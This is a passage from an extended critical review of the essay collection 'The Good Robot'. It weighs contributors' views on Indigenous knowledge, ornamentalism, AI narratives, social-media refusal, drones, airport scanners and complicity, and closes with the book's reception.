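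Engineers can learn from this without believing that stones speak. Lewis said that people can work within several systems of knowledge at once, as he does at a university. He wanted engineers to notice how narrow their own idea of intelligence is. The qualities that make someone an intelligent member of the Hawaiian community are not necessarily those that American society rewards, and they may include contributing to the well-being of other people and the land. He thought the standard AI models of 2022 could not deal with this. Models can do far more now, but their scores still depend on which tests people choose.

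Lewis made a similar point about bias. Engineers define it as a mathematical fault that they can correct, so a system may pass every check and still do harm. His example was Britain's surveillance cameras. Their facial recognition software may work perfectly, but someone first had to decide that watching a whole town was an acceptable way to run a society. He said that engineers who never consider such social decisions are "really crappy engineers". He presented social understanding as part of technical competence, which may persuade engineers who think ethics is somebody else's job.

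For Lewis, good technology responds to local conditions, and his main proposal is to change who is present when people decide what to make. He organised a small trial workshop at MIT with the artist Scott Benesiinaabandan, the Anishinaabe language keeper Alan Corbiere and Jim Glass, a computer scientist who works on language. He wanted their different kinds of knowledge to shape a system from the start, because users who give feedback on a finished one can only "tweak it around the edges". As a young researcher, he worked at an institute where linguists, physicists and engineers might spend a whole afternoon on five minutes of video of air traffic controllers, each seeing something the others had missed.

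In the longer term, Lewis wanted Indigenous communities to be able to build their own systems from the ground up, and he was keen for them to use AI. One knowledge keeper had told him that machine learning resembles having a vision, because both reveal patterns that people cannot see in everyday life. The interview's closest example of a finished design is the work of Kite, who builds her own performance instruments to express Lakota ways of knowing. Lewis did not describe how a chatbot would differ if its makers regarded it as kin.

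### Women as ornaments

In their introduction to *Good technology is/not Asian women*, the editors explain that Anne Anlin Cheng uses the term "ornamentalism" to describe how Western culture has cast East Asian women as both people and decorative objects. The term plays on "orientalism", the word for Western fantasies about Asia. The editors quote Cheng's description of a woman "too aestheticized to suffer injury but so aestheticized that she invites injury". People admire such a woman as an object, and so do not notice that she can be hurt.

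In The Good Robot's *Anne Anlin Cheng on Gender, Technology, and Racial Embodiment* (2021), Cheng said that a film or painting can suggest Asian femininity without showing a woman, with only a swish of silk, some perfume or a piece of porcelain. She traced the association back to Plato, who in her account called deceptively ornate speech "oriental". She calls the woman in this tradition the "yellow woman", an ugly term that she could not bring herself to say for most of her adult life. She uses it to make people acknowledge a painful kind of racism and does not want to turn it into a compliment.

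Cheng calls this figure the original cyborg because she was already part person and part object. This helps explain why science fiction films such as *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina* have so many artificial women who look like geishas or concubines. Cheng also connects robots with slavery. After abolition, employers replaced enslaved Black workers with Chinese labourers, and the robot is the next replacement, a worker that need not count as human. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, which supports this connection.

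Cheng's main example is the 2017 Hollywood version of *Ghost in the Shell*, in which Scarlett Johansson plays a cyborg called the Major. At the end, the audience learns that the human part inside the Major's white body came from a Japanese girl. Cheng finds that the plot uses race and gender in two opposite ways. It erases the girl's origins to make a machine, then reveals them so that the audience will feel for the machine as a person. But the film adapts a Japanese manga in which the Major is also a manufactured woman, so Western fantasy cannot fully explain her.

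In an interview that Mackereth published as *Neda Atanasoski on AI, Racial Capitalism and Labour*, Atanasoski linked the deferential feminine voices of Siri and Alexa to the women who once worked in secretarial pools. She proposed judging a technology by the relationships it encourages or makes difficult. Her essay with Felicity Amaya Schaeffer describes good technology as a portal to other worlds.

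Asked what good technology looks like, Cheng said she did not know, because she had no moral yardstick for it, and that she was more interested in the ethics of how people make and use it. She gives engineers no instructions, but her reading of the film rules out giving a robot servant a white face instead of an Asian one as a remedy. A company that did this would be changing the robot's appearance while keeping it a servant, as the film does with the Major. A designer might get further by asking why the machine needs a woman's face or voice, and what it encourages users to expect from women.

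### Stories about AI

Kanta Dihal thinks films like these influence what people build and what the public will accept. She was leading a Cambridge project on stories about AI around the world when she recorded The Good Robot's *Decolonising AI Narratives with Kanta Dihal*. White men in Britain and North America wrote most of the influential stories, some more than 100 years ago. Companies from the same countries now export AI along with the same promises about the future, and people elsewhere may reasonably say they don't want that future.

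The robot apocalypse is Dihal's best example of a local story mistaken for a universal one. In English-language fiction, a machine as intelligent as a human usually competes with humans for control of the planet. Dihal said that older philosophies in Japan and China, which treat humans as one kind of intelligent being among many, make it easier to imagine living with such a machine. Agüera y Arcas was puzzled by talk of competing with technology, which he thinks is as much a part of humans as a shell is of a snail.

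Dihal's comparison is a good reason to stop treating conflict as the only possible outcome, but it doesn't establish how likely conflict is. Showing where a fear comes from does not show that it is mistaken. Whether an advanced system would escape human control depends on how it works and what people let it do. Hayles, who has spent her career studying such stories, still thought it would be wrong to develop advanced AI if it meant human extinction.

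Dihal also saw problems in stories from outside the West. Friendly stories about robots that look after old people are popular in Japan and South Korea, but she pointed out that they make care, which has mostly been women's work, seem easy to hand over to a machine. The usual justification is that an ageing country has too few carers. Dihal said that plenty of people in the world could do the work, but the country does not consider them suitable. This suggests that a better philosophy will not produce better machines by itself, since a society can be at ease with nonhuman intelligence and still prefer robots to foreign nurses.

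Dihal wanted publishers and readers to make room for stories that already exist. She recommended Annalee Newitz's *Autonomous*, about a military robot working out its gender, and P. Djèlí Clark's fiction about clockwork beings in an alternative Cairo. Her recommendations do not amount to a design method, and she gave no example of an engineer whose reading of fiction had changed a product. In the same part of the book, Michele Elam calls good technology a mirror to ourselves.

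Her comments on medicine are more practical. Medical technology has saved many infants, but researchers often did harm while developing it, for instance by testing treatments only on men. Improvements tended to come after people resisted. She wanted the development to be good as well as the product. For a care robot, that would mean involving the people who give and receive care before anyone decided to build a robot, since they might ask for more carers instead.

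## Resistance, disagreement among the contributors, and the reviews

The four contributors to Good Rebellions, the last part of the book, would side with carers who turned down a robot. They distrust the people who own and pay for technology, but they differ about what to do.

### Four kinds of resistance

Jack Halberstam, a professor of English and gender studies at Columbia University, wrote the closing essay, "Good Technology Is a Fantasy". He adapted it from a 2021 interview with The Good Robot, where the fantasy was the old one that people would invent robots to do the work nobody likes. He said that this had not happened, and that technology had also failed to clean up the environment or reduce inequality. But he would accept the term "good technology" for technology that serves as "a platform for doing some of the hard work" of social justice.

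Halberstam was hardest on social media. He said that people think they are sharing things with friends, while companies collect their data and sell them products. Someone with a huge following may believe that readers care about her opinions, but the company values her followers as an audience for advertisements. He had written a short manifesto, "Get Off", which he described as whimsical, urging people to leave. Users would withhold their posts and data as strikers withhold their labour. His model was the general strike as the Argentinian feminist Verónica Gago describes it, which includes unpaid domestic workers, the unemployed and homeless people.

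Drage objected that people already know how social media companies make money, and stay because they like producing content. She had just described how police in Baltimore used a company called Geofeedia to find Instagram photos of people at the 2015 Freddie Gray protests. The police ran the faces through facial recognition and arrested those with outstanding warrants. She doubted that many of the protesters would leave Instagram even after that. Halberstam more or less agreed. Following the philosopher Paul Preciado, he said that people are addicted to the technologies that regulate them.

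The comparison with a strike has another weakness. Strikers usually have a demand and go back to work when they win it, but Halberstam did not name a demand. Someone who leaves on their own loses touch with friends, and the company barely notices. A demand that companies stop giving the police access to photos, for example, would give people a reason to leave together and to return once it was met.

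Frances Negrón-Muntaner, a filmmaker who also teaches at Columbia, converted a cash machine to ask people what they valued, record their answers and pay them in an invented currency. She described the project in The Good Robot's *Frances Negrón-Mutaner on Repurposing an ATM, Joy and Decolonial Politics* (2021), the interview behind "Good Technology Is Free (At Least for a Moment)". Puerto Rico was in a debt crisis, and she reasoned that people with limited money have to decide what they value. She launched the machine in February 2019, according to Columbia Magazine's *A New Type of Social Currency*, and people could spend the bills at places such as cafés, theatres and museums.

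Negrón-Muntaner and the graphic artist Sarabel Santos-Negrón had spent eight months designing the six bills, which honoured people such as a feminist poet and a 19th-century Black educator. About half of Puerto Ricans lived in poverty, and many of the 42 participating organisations and businesses sold food, so she expected people to spend the money, but after two or three days the businesses told her that nobody was spending it. People queued for hours to get a particular bill, and some laughed or wept when they received it. She called what they felt "decolonial joy", a shared sense that they could live in a world that was not colonial.

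The unspent bills are good evidence that people valued something more than a free lunch, though they may well have kept the handsome bills as souvenirs of a temporary art project. The bills are less encouraging for another of her aims, introducing a community currency. Such a currency is supposed to help people exchange skills that employers ignore, which it cannot do if everyone keeps it.

Negrón-Muntaner later took the machine to New York. Outside the stock exchange, a police officer ordered her team to leave within about two minutes and told them not to touch the machine, in case it was a bomb. Passers-by on Wall Street told her to get away from them. The reception was warmer elsewhere in the city, and more than 1,000 New Yorkers took part. Some Puerto Ricans there asked what she would do with the recordings, of which she had gathered about 3,000 in all. She acknowledged that converted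 technology carries its history and may not give people everything they want.

Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT wrote "Good Technology Challenges Power". She once programmed project management software for large corporations, and began to wonder what she was doing with her life. In the Good Robot interview behind her essay, she said that data work is expensive, so companies usually end up deciding what counts as good. She did not expect justice to win, because companies answer to shareholders who measure success by profit. She thought audits of algorithms were worthwhile but objected to treating them as the answer. She put more hope in activism and in governments that regulate before harm occurs.

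D'Ignazio also described activists who use data against the powerful. María Salguero collects records of femicides, or gender-based killings, in Mexico, and groups across Latin America compile similar records from news reports. Some publish their own figures to challenge the government's. Others have painted the names of murdered women in alphabetical order across a huge public square. D'Ignazio was working with these groups to design tools for them.

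Halberstam wants bodies that are "better at evading technological recognition", whereas these activists want the public to recognise deaths that officials have neglected. The two aims are compatible if what matters is who keeps the records and whom the keepers can hold to account with them. But even a sympathetic record-keeper who relies on news reports will miss women whose deaths no journalist covered.

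Kate Chandler of Georgetown University wrote "Good Technology Subverts Militarism". Her Good Robot interview, *Kate Chandler on Drone Warfare and Undoing Everyday Militarism*, took place on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. She said that nobody should call a technology good or bad in itself, because it is bound up with relationships between people, including the one between its makers and whoever pays them.

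Chandler traced drones back to the 1930s, when the US Navy used the word as a code name for pilotless aircraft. The name suggested an insect that people could easily control. During the Second World War, the Navy tried to turn drones into flying torpedoes, which Americans called "American kamikazes", and paid the electronics company RCA to develop television for them. The weapon failed badly, but Chandler said this work made the domestic television sets of the 1950s possible.

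She thought AI was moving in the other direction, from companies to the armed forces. She put that year's proposed American budget for military AI at $5 billion and argued that such money would produce AI designed for war. Universities receive some of it, and she wanted academics to question where their funding came from. She also imagined an "anti-target" system that would identify people in order to protect them from attack.

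Her history of television does not fit her argument about money very well, since the Navy paid for a guided weapon and the technology became home entertainment. An early bookseller's listing of *The Good Robot* gave her essay the title "Good Technology Defies its Military Origins", which would suit that history better. The anti-target idea has a problem too, because identifying the people whom nobody should attack would probably take much the same surveillance as choosing targets, so their safety would depend on who controlled the system.

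### Is good technology possible?

Hongladarom and Halberstam seem to give opposite answers. Hongladarom wants people to ask how to hold technology to account, as they do with politicians, while Halberstam wants them to ask first why they have a particular technology at all.

They are partly talking about different things. Nobody can live without technology in general, which, as Halberstam pointed out, includes the knife and fork, but people can live without Facebook, as everyone did until 2004. Hongladarom's comparison allows for this, because voters can abolish an office as well as replace the person who holds it. To really hold technology to account, the public would need both powers, so that it could get rid of some systems and apply Hongladarom's three conditions to the rest.

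They would still disagree about how often this is likely to work. Hongladarom has some faith in well-written laws. Halberstam said that he had gone from optimism to pessimism about machines over 30 years, and that new technology tends to leave old divisions between rich and poor in place. His pessimism is a reason to watch regulators closely, but it doesn't show that regulation fails. The King County ban on facial recognition, which Lee's coalition helped to win, is a small piece of evidence for Hongladarom's view, even though it was a refusal of the technology.

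Negrón-Muntaner took a more practical approach, saying that bad technology is much easier to identify than good technology, which people can argue about endlessly. Bad technology destroys the environment, for example, or limits how people can live. People may therefore agree to stop a harmful technology even if they would never agree on an ideal one.

### Repairing or refusing the airport scanner

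Airport body scanners can illustrate the dispute about inclusion, though no contributor applies both approaches to them as this section does. Halberstam, who is ambiguously gendered, said that American scanners sort travellers into pink or blue and always find something inconsistent about his body. On his last three trips, security staff had not known whether a man or a woman should pat him down.

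A developer who favoured inclusion would test the scanner with transgender and non-binary travellers and find that having only two gender categories causes false alarms. The developer could then rewrite the software to look for hidden objects without using gender. Fewer people would face a humiliating search, starting with their next flight.

Halberstam thinks a better scanner misses the point, though he is not against recognising more genders. He cited the trans theorist Dean Spade, who asks why the state needs to know anyone's gender. Halberstam also said that the scanners' real purpose is to strengthen the border and police people of colour, and that they have nothing to do with passengers' safety. If so, a repaired scanner could do more harm in the long run, because fewer people would complain once it stopped humiliating transgender travellers, and it would go on singling out others.

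He offered no evidence that scanners fail to find weapons, and he needs some, because many passengers presumably put up with the search because they fear a bomb. Refusing alone is also hard, since a traveller who rejects all screening misses the flight. Refusal would take a political campaign, perhaps lasting years, and transgender people would still be searched in the meantime.

Here, though, the repair would achieve part of what Spade wants, because airport staff would no longer need to classify anyone's gender. Repairing facial recognition, Keyes's example, would by contrast mean collecting images of many more faces. A repair that lets the authorities know less about people is less likely to entrench a system than one that requires more data. Masakhane is an exception, because although it also needed more data, its volunteers decided what to build with it.

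Sharma (2026) takes a harder line on inclusion in *Insufferable Tools*, although she is not replying to *The Good Robot*. She criticises what she calls "Big Tech Feminism", which her publisher describes as a system of inclusion that tries to make people of colour, queer people and others useful to the technology industry, which sees them as "broken machines". Halberstam similarly said that businesses had turned transgender people into a new niche market. The criticism applies well to a company that improves a product mainly to reach more customers, but much less to the family in Alper's interview who set up a cheap tablet for their own daughter.

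### Change from inside or outside companies

The contributors disagree less about where change comes from. Mitchell turned to legislators after her years inside companies. D'Ignazio, who works outside the industry, was disheartened by Google's firing of Gebru but encouraged by the workers who were forming a union there. Both therefore want outside pressure to support people inside companies.

Even Halberstam had some useful advice for insiders. He knew of people at Google who were developing software to rate films and other media on how they represented women and transgender people. He thought this was a good idea, but worried that the software might count 59 appearances of a woman alone on screen and give a high score even if she talked about her boyfriend the whole time. The developers could act on that criticism without leaving the company, and more easily than anyone at Google could act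 on his call to withhold data from companies like theirs.

The editors have ties to both sides. McInerney told Chandler that she and Drage were working with a major multinational technology company on feminist approaches to AI ethics, and that hype about AI made it harder to use AI well. This work gives them access to people who build systems, but presumably only while the company wants their advice. By contrast, Lee's coalition in Washington state opposed a bill that Amazon supported, and did not need Amazon's permission to do so.

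### What complicity settles

The editors tell anyone looking for a pure position that every useful technology involves complicity. In the episode of The Good Robot about the book, Drage mentioned a colleague with diabetes who depends on medical devices to stay alive. The companies that make them also make products she strongly opposes, because those products encourage people to count calories and promote eating disorders. Drage concluded that no technology is perfect and that there are only "ideas and compromises and politics".

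The editors also found complicity in things they own or use. Drage loves her Dyson hair styler but not Dyson, and she paid for the styler in the kind of instalments she said can make people go broke. McInerney knits with wool, although she eats few animal products and has doubts about using them for clothes. She also enjoys social media but suspects it may be bad for society.

This reply does show that a technology can be worth using even if it has ethical problems, and that its users are entitled to criticise its makers. Nobody could fairly ask Drage's colleague to give up her glucose monitor. Halberstam, too, can dislike border surveillance and still have good reason to want his Global Entry card back. He had agreed to a deep background check to get the card, which speeds up travellers' passage across the American border. After five years the authorities refused to renew it. He had not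 been arrested for anything, and could only guess that the reason was his use of two names, Judith and Jack.

But if complicity covers knitting needles as well as Facebook, it gives little help in deciding which to give up. It would be more useful to ask whether the user could stop without serious harm, and whether the maker could end the damage and still sell the product. A person with diabetes cannot safely do without treatment, but the monitor's maker could drop its calorie-counting products and keep making monitors. Most people could leave Facebook with less harm, though activists who organise there would lose more. If Halberstam is right that collecting data is the point of the business, its owners could not easily stop. The case for refusal is therefore much stronger for Facebook than for the monitor.

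The word may also spread the blame too evenly. The patient needs the monitor, but managers chose to sell the other products and could stop.

### Reviews, sales and the next book

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. The publisher quotes one sentence from *Choice*, an American magazine that reviews academic books for libraries. *Choice* calls the book a "marvelous collection" of 22 short essays that come from a podcast. Apart from "marvelous", this only describes the format. Publishers pick such extracts for their praise, so the quotation doesn't show whether the reviewer had reservations. Johnson's review is of *Feminist AI*, not this book.

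Most of the other attention came from people and institutions connected with the book, so it does not count as independent judgement of its arguments. Gates Cambridge, which had funded McInerney's doctorate, announced the book on publication day. Hongladarom, who wrote one of the essays, leads the South-East Asian hub of the A+ Alliance's Feminist AI project, and the alliance predicted in a notice about the essay that the book would appeal to a broad audience. In April 2024, Georgetown University held a panel on *The Good Robot* with the editors and the contributors Hayles, Chandler, Atanasoski and Keyes. McInerney also gave a talk about the book at Cambridge's alumni festival that September.

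There is little evidence about sales either. In the podcast episode about the book, McInerney said that the first printing had already sold out, but joked that the publisher might have printed only "like three copies". A printing of a few hundred copies can sell out without the book reaching a wide public.

McInerney and Drage have since written *Reprogram* (Princeton University Press, 2026), about feminists who are trying to change AI, including computer scientists who program beyond the gender binary and union members who stand up to technology companies. The publisher's description, which quotes no reviews, says the book explains why changing AI is possible as well as necessary. That is a more definite position than the editors took in *The Good Robot*, where they let Hongladarom and Halberstam answer the question for themselves.
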